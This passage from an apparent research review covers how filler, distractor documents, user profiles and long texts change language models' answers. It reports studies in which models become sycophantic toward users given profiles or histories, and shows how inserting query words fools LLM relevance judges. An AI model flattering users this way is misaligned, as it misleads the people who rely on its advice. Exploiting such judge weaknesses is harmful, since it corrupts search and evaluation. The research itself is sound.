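| Average | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same in both conditions, but instability is (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.05)/5 = 0.20 and worst-tail degradation is 0.50. Instability could miss some changes because the formula averages over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value. If one string of gibberish helps with a question and another hurts equally, the two effects cancel in Δᵢ.

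Both measures would be positive by chance even if the filler had no effect. If a model gets a question right half of the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 0.125 on average. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew both sets from the answers without filler, computed the two measures, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced instability from 6.7 to 4.6 percentage points and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2.

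The subtraction probably removes too much. A check used half of the answers to pick out the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the drop, so that chance in the selection could not inflate it. This gave a larger drop than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and question set.

These are the corrected results for four of the eight models, in percentage points:

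| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | Instability | Worst tail | GPQA: average change | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Across all four question sets, filler changed gpt-5.5's accuracy by at most 0.9 points and gpt-5.4's by at most 2.1. The highest instability in the study was 13.6 points and the highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2, both on GPQA but in different models. Mistral-Large-3 fits the description of hidden instability well, since its accuracy fell by only 3 points overall but by 53 on its worst tenth of questions. The Gemini model fits it less well, because an ordinary accuracy test would have caught its 8.5-point rise after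 10,000 tokens of gibberish.

### Which questions change

Results on most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. These questions differed from model to model, and the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA.

Noise can't explain such a low correlation between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers on MMLU-Pro into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. So a tester can't use one model to find questions that will be fragile for another. Whether a question was ambiguous made no difference. The best predictor was the model's uncertainty without filler, which had a correlation of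 0.21 with the size of the change but almost none with its direction.

The answers suggest one way that filler can change whether the model is correct. For the sum 22 / 2 + 9, gpt-5.4 without filler first chose the option "19", then worked out that the answer was 20 and corrected itself. With filler, it again chose "19" but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Filler could also help, as when the model was asked which of ten vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which is not a vowel, without filler and correctly chose E with it. On MMLU-Pro, miscalculation accounted for 62% of the errors that filler introduced and 37% of those it removed.

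In both examples the model gave its answer before its explanation. Zhang and colleagues had turned reasoning off where they could and used the lowest setting elsewhere. When they prompted gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a low level of reasoning made gpt-5.4 much more stable, though more reasoning did not steadily reduce its worst-tail degradation. The largest figures are therefore a poor guide to the stability of models that reason before they answer.

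Training to follow instructions appears to increase instability. In tests of smaller models with 1,000 tokens of filler, it rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 in gemma-4-12B after this training, although both models became more accurate.

### Four kinds of filler

With gpt-5.4, Zhang and colleagues compared the invented words with three other kinds of filler: random tokens from a model's vocabulary, web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same set. All four caused instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The earlier questions caused the most, perhaps because they looked most like the task. They are also the least pure filler, because they show the model what kind of answer to give. Zhang and colleagues did not match their length to the other fillers.

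The order of the other fillers depended on the questions. Invented words produced the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA. Web pages are more coherent than random tokens and invented words, but they did not rank consistently above or below them, which would be expected if coherence had a steady effect. The fillers did affect some of the same questions. The average correlation between their effects was modest, at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, but well above the correlation between models.

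Ten tokens of invented words were enough to cause some instability. Ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 for gpt-5.4 and 0.24 for gpt-5.5. The correlations between ten and 100 tokens were higher, at 0.59 and 0.54. With so little text, the presence of an extra message could matter as much as the gibberish inside it. Replacing the gibberish with a greeting would test this.

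### Coherent and shuffled filler

The web pages and the random tokens differ in much more than coherence. Shuffling one text is a cleaner test, because both versions contain the same sentences. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used this design to test 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma hid one sentence containing the answer in a long text of either Paul Graham's essays or scientific papers. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the hidden sentence was to write every week. Chroma tested the models with the filler sentences in their original order and with them shuffled across the whole text.

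All 18 models did better with the shuffled text. This is surprising, because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than among other stray sentences. As an explanation, Chroma suggests only that structure may affect how models distribute their attention. It reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Shuffling sentences across the whole text reduces coherence and also breaks up clusters of sentences on the same topic. Sentences about writing, which are grouped together in the original, end up scattered among sentences about other things. The text as a whole keeps its vocabulary, but any one stretch loses most of its cohesion. Shuffling only within paragraphs would leave the clusters in place.

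Chroma sells a search database, and Greyling points out in *LLM Context Rot* that evidence against long prompts is good for its business. This is a reason for caution about the main claim in Chroma's report, that models get less reliable as prompts grow. It matters less for the shuffling result, which has no obvious commercial benefit for Chroma.

No academic study seems to have repeated this comparison, and the closest ones have mixed results on whether structure helps. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models searched a long text for one sequence among near-copies. They did badly when the near-copies were scattered, but recovered completely when the near-copies were grouped with the right sequence. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compared distracting documents in order of search rank with the same ones in random order, and which order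 gave better results depended on the model.

Other experiments shuffle the evidence itself, so they don't test filler. In *eTracer* (2026), shuffling the sentences of a source lowered a model's score for detecting contradictions by 21.1%. By contrast, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) shuffled an Agatha Christie novel in blocks of four sentences and found that two models could still judge which of two passages came first.

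Coherence matters when the task is to predict the text itself. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on the general frequency of words when they predict the next one. Models relied on frequency less as they read further into an intact passage. When the same tokens were shuffled, models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families kept relying on it throughout, which is sensible because shuffled text gives them little else to go on. The passages came with no question, so this result does not show that coherent filler changes a model's answer to a question about something else.

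### Random and distracting documents

Search systems produce a different kind of filler, documents on the right subject that lack the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared these "distracting" documents with "random" ones drawn from 21 million Wikipedia passages. The random documents were irrelevant but coherent, as in Yeh and Li's experiment. Every prompt also contained a document with the answer. For the question of who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, a distracting document describes the ship's changes of ownership without naming Lando Calrissian, the correct answer, and a random one covers the history of Android.

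The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, in percent, with the answer-bearing document placed next to the question.

| Documents added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |

Distracting documents do much more harm than random ones. Surprisingly, 14 random documents gave better results than none, but this depended on the arrangement and the model. When the document containing the answer came first, far from the question, accuracy with 14 random documents was only 35.3%. When it was next to the question, adding eight random documents raised the MPT model's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.1% and lowered Falcon's from 43.3% to 37.0%.

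The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of "up to 35%", is relative. It comes from a more realistic test, in which the search system supplied four documents that might not contain the answer. Adding 15 random documents raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

Cuconasu and colleagues also replaced the random Wikipedia passages with Reddit posts and with nonsense sentences made of random words. Both raised accuracy further, so the gain did not require coherent text. The researchers tentatively suggest that without noise a model's attention can become too concentrated on a few tokens, which degrades its output. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) also found that one kind of noise raised average accuracy, by 3.32% in one model and 1.65% in another.

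*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the original results, then looked at the wrong answers. The original prompt demanded an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The program also stopped every response after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, used the chat format that the models were trained on, and allowed 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, again with the document containing the answer next to the question.

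| Model | Original prompt: no random documents | 14 random | Revised prompt: no random documents | 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the original prompt, Llama-3 did much better when random documents were added because they made one kind of failure rarer. Without them, 73.6% of its responses contained placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and nearly all of those were wrong. With the revised prompt, the benefit disappears in all five models. Sanborn and colleagues explain the dilution effect in a similar way, attributing the gap between two conditions to a distorted baseline.

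Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points with a second revised prompt, which let the model say it was unsure, so the effect did not disappear entirely. The evidence for a gap between distracting and random documents is stronger. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the harm from distracting documents, though only with the original prompt. In *UNREAL* (2026), documents from a search system also hurt more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of documents.

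### Competing statements and sheer length

Distracting documents could harm a model's predictions because they resemble the evidence or because they contain competing answers. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate these two causes using invented facts. The evidence is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question asks for that code. The neutral filler consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler consists of sentences of the same form as the evidence but about randomly chosen nouns, so some of them give the river a different code.

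Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the code at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of it, but only 11% to 21% of the time with 8,000 tokens or more of competing filler. Competing sentences resemble the evidence, but they did little harm in this task unless they gave the river another code. Liu measures the harm as the fall in the natural logarithm of the right code's probability. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the average fall was 0.02 when the competing sentences were about other nouns. When at least one sentence gave the river another code, the fall was 2.24, which leaves about a ninth of the original probability.

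When a prompt gives the river two codes, the question has no single right answer, because nothing marks either sentence as the true one. Splitting the probability evenly between the two codes would give a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With one rival code in a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the model's loss was 1.37, so an even split would account for about half of it. With two rivals, an even split would give 1.10, and the model's loss was 2.24. Real distracting documents differ from this filler because a careful reader can usually tell that they don't answer the question.

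Liu's results with neutral filler also bear on whether length alone reduces accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put filler between the evidence and the question and found that five models lost accuracy even when they could recite the evidence exactly. One version of the experiment masked the filler from the model's attention but kept the evidence and question the same distance apart. When Liu applied this masking to the river task, accuracy fell to about 50% at 32,000 tokens, whereas the same filler left visible did not reduce accuracy. Masking creates a long gap between positions that never occurs in training, so it is a poor substitute for harmless text.

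Length may still matter for harder tasks. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) kept a passage with the answer and added unrelated passages from the same set of questions. Increasing the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens lowered gpt-4.1's accuracy from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with the answer in one place, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require several facts. They used only coherent passages as filler, so separating the effect of length from that of content requires a control with random filler of the same length.

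The effect of merely adding text also depends on which text the experimenter adds. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same length of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Blank space is therefore a far worse control than neutral filler, even though it seems emptier.

### Memorized text after related and unrelated documents

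The experiments so far measure whether answers are right or wrong. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*) instead measured how readily a model reproduces text from its training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. They sampled 50,000 web texts from a public training collection and split each into an opening of 32, 64 or 128 tokens and a 32-token continuation. They computed ℓ, the log-probability of the exact continuation, given the opening alone and given the opening preceded by a document. A search system chose the most similar document in a collection as the relevant context and the least similar as the irrelevant one.

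They define a generic effect *G* and a semantic effect *S*:

*G* = ℓ(irrelevant) − ℓ(none)

*S* = ℓ(relevant) − ℓ(irrelevant).

*S* is the relevance contrast from the Greek example. *G* includes any effect of coherence, because the irrelevant documents are mostly ordinary prose, so it is not quite the same as the generic effect in that example. The next table gives the averages for texts the model was fairly likely to reproduce.

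| Model | *G*, 32 tokens | *G*, 64 | *G*, 128 | *S*, 32 tokens | *S*, 64 | *S*, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +0.52 | +0.52 | +0.05 | −3.35 | −1.11 | −0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.42 | −0.32 | +0.14 | −2.05 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Falcon-7B | −0.94 | +0.56 | +0.42 | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.16 |

The semantic effect is negative in every case, so a related document makes a memorized continuation less probable than an unrelated one does. For Llama with the shortest openings, the effect of −3.35 makes the continuation about 28 times less probable. The sign of the generic effect depends on the model and the length of the opening. For Falcon with 64-token openings, comparing the related document only with no document would give +0.33 and suggest that related text makes memorized output more probable, although it makes such output less probable than unrelated text does.

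A few large changes influence these averages. For OLMo with the two longer openings, *S* was negative for only 47% of the texts. With an instruction in the prompt, *S* was weaker in most cases, and its average turned positive in three of the nine. Satvaty and colleagues say they included a text if its continuation passed a threshold in any of the three conditions. By their other figures, at most 136 texts could qualify for Llama with 32-token openings, but the average for that case covers 318.

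Most texts that were easy to extract remained easy to extract in all three conditions, and the changes were mostly near the threshold. In one of the exceptions, Llama was unlikely to continue the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" word for word, but the exact continuation became about 250,000 times as probable when the opening followed a retrieved discussion of what to call a person who loves silence.

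## User profiles and conversation histories

Many chatbots put a record of the user in the prompt before each new question, either the whole conversation so far or a short profile that a model has written from earlier conversations. A model might respond to what this context reveals about the user, or just to having a long conversation before the question. The usual worry is sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how sycophancy changes with context and included a control that helps to separate the two explanations.

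### Advice after two weeks of conversation

The participants were 38 students at 11 US colleges. For two weeks, they used the researchers' chatbot for questions they would normally ask another one. It ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each participant's exchanges in one continuous conversation. Participants made an average of 90 queries each, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

Jain and colleagues then put ten requests for advice to five models. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and picked only cases in which the forum had decided that they were. In one, a guest brings some non-vegan dishes to a vegan friend's dinner. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong, and an answer that did not counted as sycophantic. (On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the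 majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.)

Besides no context at all, there were three kinds of context:

| Context | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Synthetic conversation | ChatGPT-generated exchanges about facts and writing tasks, strung together at random to the length of one participant's history |
| History | The participant's own two weeks of conversation |
| Profile | A summary of the participant's personality in at most 20 sentences, which a model wrote from the history |

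The next table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context, then the percentage-point change with each context. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | No context | Synthetic | History | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
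| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |

Profiles had by far the largest effect in three of the models. But besides differing in content, a profile is much shorter than a history, and it came with an instruction to answer on the basis of the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the models a stranger's profile with the same instruction would test that.

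### The synthetic conversation as a placebo

The synthetic conversation serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It matches the real history in length and question-and-answer format but contains nothing about the participant, so any change it causes does not depend on knowledge of the user. It raised agreement about as much as the real history did in GPT 4.1 Mini, and nearly as much in Gemini. Without this control, Gemini's whole rise of 11.7 points would have looked like a response to information about the user.

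Even the remaining gap of 2.5 points in Gemini may be an overestimate. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the figure for histories applies only to the eight participants who were neither. Averaged over all 38 participants using the published coefficients, the rise for histories is about 10.0 points, compared with 9.2 for the synthetic conversation.

Jain and colleagues report that neither a history nor a profile significantly changed GPT 5.1's agreement, which makes the model look unaffected by both. But the synthetic conversation lowered its agreement by 8.8 points. Compared with that conversation, the history raised agreement by 13.7 points, or about 11 averaged over all participants. They did not test this difference, but it is large relative to the standard errors of the two estimates (0.9 and 3.5 points). GPT 5.1 may therefore respond to the content of a history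 more than most of the other models do, with that response hidden by the effect of having any conversation at all.

Llama's figures are less reliable. The model produced gibberish after many of the contexts, so Jain and colleagues left out 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the histories. Llama's two figures therefore come from different sets of contexts.

The rise after unrelated text also makes "sycophancy" a doubtful name for part of the effect, since that text contained no user to flatter. The judge checked only whether a response hinted at wrongdoing, so a model that gives blander advice after any 34,000 tokens would score as more sycophantic, even if it had no tendency to defer to anyone.

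The placebo is imperfect because it changes more than the personal information. Its exchanges are short, ChatGPT wrote both sides of them, and no single person speaks throughout. Using another participant's history would have avoided these differences, and the researchers had 37 others to choose from for each participant. They also didn't test scrambled or random text, so the rise after the synthetic conversations could come from coherent conversation or from length alone.

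### Agreement and political views

In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who rely on one model for a long time may end up in an echo chamber. In the study's second experiment, which is more relevant to this concern, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed and explained government policies on US political topics, with and without a participant's history. The participant then rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views.

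A conversation history made no significant difference by itself; the ratings rose only when the model could infer the participant's politics. Participants had also rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each model described their views. Each step up that scale was associated with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For the advice, agreement was not significantly associated with how well a model described the participant's personality.

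Mirroring someone's politics seems to require information about them, but part of the rise in agreement does not. The evidence on politics is weaker because the researchers did not assign how much each history revealed, and people who discuss politics with a chatbot may differ in other ways. Participants rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt. The researchers could have measured this variation by comparing two answers generated without any history.

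### Somebody else's profile

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison with invented users in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to make a model agree unduly with a claim when talking to a particular persona. They labelled the claims beforehand so that models would not be penalized for agreeing with sound ones. Each prompt had a one-paragraph profile of that persona, a one-paragraph profile of a very different persona, or no profile. Some prompts also included 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, either with a persona or about mathematics, science and coding.

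These are the average changes in undue agreement across 14 models, in percentage points:

| Earlier conversation | No profile | The persona's own profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 |
| Technical | −1.45 | +2.42 |
| The persona's own | +1.71 | +3.53 |

All 14 models agreed more when given a profile that matched the user, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A stranger's profile hardly changed agreement, so the effect depends on whose profile it is. However, each message was written for its persona, so a matching profile fits both the question and the user.

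The results for conversations were different. Every kind of conversation that included a persona raised agreement, by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the persona was a stranger. The increase from the persona's own conversation was at the bottom of that range. A model apparently becomes more agreeable after a personal conversation with anyone, and a technical conversation of the same length does not have this effect.

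The table also shows that the profile's effect depends on the conversation. The profile adds 6.97 points with no conversation, 3.87 with a technical one and 1.82 with the persona's own. Distance could explain part of this decline, because the conversation separates the profile from the question. But the two conversations are equally long, so distance can't explain the further drop from 3.87 to 1.82. The persona's own conversation probably provides some of the same information as the profile.

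The unrelated placebo conversation raised agreement in three of Jain and colleagues' five models, while the technical one lowered it slightly on average. The models and measures differed, and an average over 14 models can hide opposite effects. The texts also differed, and pages of exact answers to technical questions may make a model more likely to correct mistakes. As in the experiments with meaningless filler, the effect of adding text depends on which text is added.

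Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found signs of both a general and a specific effect. They tested 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers, each with 20 different user contexts. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the contexts led to sycophantic answers, while for only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. Yet when they reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

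These results are compatible if nearly any profile makes a model take its user's side, and the profile's content determines which side that is. But all the questions had already produced sycophancy, which inflates the 57.8% figure. Testing profiles of the same length that state no preference would show how much of the effect depends on a stated preference.

### Personal and similar records

An earlier experiment separated two kinds of relevance in a profile. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, used tasks in which the right answer depends on the person, such as writing a headline as a particular author would, or predicting how many stars a reviewer will give a product. A profile here is a set of records of what the person did before, each with an input (an article) and an output (the headline the author gave it). Wu and colleagues added one record to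 the prompt and chose it in four ways:

| | Chosen at random | Most similar to the current input |
|---|---|---|
| From other users | Neither property | Semantic only |
| From the same user | Personal only | Both |

This design tests all four combinations of whose records are used (the user's own or another user's) and whether their subject matches closely, while keeping the number of records fixed. The search for similar records from other users covered about as many records as one user typically has, so other users' records could not gain an advantage from a larger pool.

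In a small model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned, similar records from other users improved performance on two of the six tasks and worsened it on the other four. Records from the same user worked better on most tasks even when chosen at random, and choosing a similar one helped further on almost all of them. Similarity therefore helped mainly when the record came from the same user. The prompt contained only one record, so consistency among records can't explain the advantage of using the user's own.

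They then combined the inputs of some records with the outputs of others. The person's past outputs mattered most, while the inputs and their correct pairing with outputs usually mattered little, much as Min and colleagues had found for labelled demonstrations. Product ratings were the exception, since a "4" means little without the review it belongs to. Leaving out the inputs also made room for more records, which raised the score on a film-tagging task from 0.571 to 0.626.

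The two models had 250 million and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, which was not fine-tuned, gained less from personal records. The results may not hold for current models.

### Beliefs after a long text

The same problem arises when a model accumulates text that isn't about the user. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and asked them before and after whether they supported or opposed statements on subjects such as gun control. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4.

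To test whether information about the topic caused the changes, they scored every sentence of a text by its similarity to the survey topic. They then either masked the *k* most similar sentences, replacing each with a marker, or gave the model only those sentences. Masking leaves the rest of the text in order. Keeping only the most similar sentences removes the rest, which also makes the text much shorter and less coherent.

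They tried this with three conservative and three progressive texts and ten topics. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 16.7%. With the full progressive texts, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 10.0%. The table gives the percentage of changed answers after each manipulation.

| Model and texts | Manipulation | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 200 |
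|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, conservative | Masked | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| | Only these kept | 76.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4, progressive | Masked | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 53.4 |
| | Only these kept | 63.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, conservative | Masked | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| | Only these kept | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, progressive | Masked | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
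| | Only these kept | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Masking more sentences did not steadily reduce the changes. Geng and colleagues conclude that the changes come mainly from the broader framing that builds up over the whole text, rather than from specific information on the topic. They add that the selected sentences alone do not change beliefs as much.

The figures for Grok on conservative texts contradict that last point, because 50 sentences changed as many answers as the full text did. The sentences on the topic and the rest of the text were each enough to change answers, as one would expect if a political book makes its position clear throughout. At 20 words a sentence, a text of 80,000 words has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 leaves 95% of it. The method also finds sentences that resemble the topic, and these don't always bear on the answer. For example, an argument for limited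 government bears on gun control without mentioning guns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores capture similarity, not deeper relevance.

Each percentage also covers only about 30 answers, so one answer shifts it by 3.3 points and the standard error is roughly 5 to 9 points. No whole number of answers out of 30 gives 27.8%, so some answers must be missing. DeepSeek changed so few answers that its rows can hardly show an effect of either manipulation.

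The direction of the changes is better evidence about the effect of content. Geng and colleagues report that reading consistently moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. Conservative and progressive books are both long, coherent and political, so length or coherence alone would not push beliefs in opposite directions. Some answers might still change after any long text, or when a model answers the same question twice. An 80,000-word text on an unrelated subject, such as beekeeping, would be a control for these changes.

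## What the constructed inputs change by accident

Each experiment so far deliberately changed one property of the input, but most also changed others. The table shows eight of the main cases.

| Experiment | Varied on purpose | Held constant | Also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, worked examples | Relevance or order of the numbers and wording | Questions, number of examples | Validity of the reasoning; truth of the final answer when the numbers were unrelated |
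| Niu and colleagues, factual questions | Relation between statement and question | Question | Length (a sentence or one token); wording shared with the question |
| Longpre and colleagues, swapped names | Agreement with prior knowledge | Rest of the passage | Fluency; fit between the new name and the details around it |
| Xie and colleagues, written passages | Coherence of the contradicting passage | Question, model | Author; amount of detail; wording shared with the question; traces of the old answer |
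| Adarsh and colleagues, truth directions | Relevance, against five controls | Number of words in four of the five | Number of tokens; how common the words are; agreement with prior knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues, evidence | Relevance and truth of the evidence | Question, prompt | Words that could pass as answers; format, when the text came from another field |
| Zhang and colleagues, filler | Presence of meaningless text | Question | An extra message; how natural the prompt looks |
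| Jain and colleagues, advice | Information about the user | Length, question-and-answer format | Author; length of each exchange |

Some entries in the last column have large effects of their own. ChatGPT followed a contradicting passage far less often after Xie and colleagues cut it to a bare statement, and adding one line that repeated the question made web pages more convincing to models.

### One contrast, several causes

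All eight experiments rely on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations differ in only one circumstance and their outcomes also differ, that circumstance caused the difference in outcome. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) traces this kind of reasoning back to medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon and argues that language models learn from text in this way. The method doesn't require a theory of how the cause works, but it can fail if the situations differ in any other way that affects the outcome.

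Suppose that inputs A and B differ in relevance by Δ*r*, and in other properties *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on by Δ*x*₁, Δ*x*₂ and so on. If the effects simply add up, the observed contrast in the outcome *Y* is

*Y*_A − *Y*_B = *β*_r Δ*r* + Σₖ *β*ₖ Δ*x*ₖ,

where each *β* is the effect of changing that property by one unit. The first term is the intended effect, and the sum is everything that came along by accident. The contrast equals the intended effect only if the sum is zero. This happens when the inputs match on every other property that matters, or when the accidental effects happen to cancel.

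Editing a text almost always changes something besides what the experimenter intended. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every edit to a prompt a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. For example, an experimenter who wants to change a patient's gender in a prompt has to change particular words, and the model may respond to the new words rather than to the gender.

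Word overlap is a simple example. In the invented figures for "Which continent is Greece on?", the probability of "Europe" was 0.82 after the relevant passage and 0.44 after the honey passage, a relevance contrast of 0.38. Suppose that the relevant passage also contains the words "Greece" and "continent", while the honey passage contains neither. Two more passages can show how much this matters. One is the honey passage with both words dropped in at random. The other conveys the relevant facts without either word, for example by saying that the country whose capital is Athens lies in Europe. With invented figures for these two as well, the results might be:

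| | With the question's words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Irrelevant | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The shared words account for 0.10 in the honey passage and 0.05 in the relevant one. Word overlap therefore made up between 13% and 26% of the "relevance" effect. The effect of relevance itself is 0.28 when both passages have the words and 0.33 when both lack them.

This still leaves out the word "Europe", which the relevant passages contain and the honey passages don't. Niu and colleagues found that any word in the context becomes more likely as an answer, so a fair honey passage should mention Europe too. But a passage that mentions both Greece and Europe hints at the answer, even if it is about honey. Overlap and relevance can't be fully separated, because a passage that states the answer must contain it in some form.

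### Query words that pass for relevance

Real models do mistake word overlap for relevance. Developers of search engines increasingly use language models to label how well a passage answers a query, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (dedicated to the query, with the exact answer). *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of nine models with those of human judges and found that the passages models wrongly accepted often contained the query's words. With a simple prompt, the passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

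To test whether the query words caused the errors, they built a passage for each of 53 queries from 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. They also took real passages that both the human judges and the model had labelled irrelevant. They then inserted either the whole query or its separate words at random positions in each passage.

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the random passages "perfectly relevant" because of the inserted query. Two longer prompts made this rarer. GPT-4 mislabelled random passages more often when the query was inserted intact than when its words were scattered, so it was responding to more than shared vocabulary. In the real passages, the scattered words produced wrong labels more often, but with the simple prompt most of those labels were 1, which means the passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it.

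A second experiment controls for the effect of adding any text. Alaofi and colleagues put a sentence before each passage claiming that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. The larger models, except Command-R+, still gave every random passage a 0. The false claim of relevance affected these models less than the query's words did.

The labels of 1 are arguably correct, because the real passages came from the top search results for the query and "related" is a fair description once they contain it. A 3 for a list of random words is harder to defend. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4o, mostly did not label the random passages as relevant, so the effect may be smaller now. The risk is greatest for experimenters who use a model to check their inputs, as Xie and colleagues did when they used a classifier to decide whether each passage supported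 its answer. If the checking model responds to shared words, it will approve passages even when they have little else in common with what they are meant to support.

### Matched inputs and repeated controls

The most direct remedy is to match the inputs on the unwanted property and then measure whether they do match. This measurement is called a manipulation check. For example, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares four kinds of distracting text, one of which was meant to contain names very similar to the right one. Measured overlap between names was 0.317 in that condition and at most 0.010 in the other three, while typical lengths were about the same.

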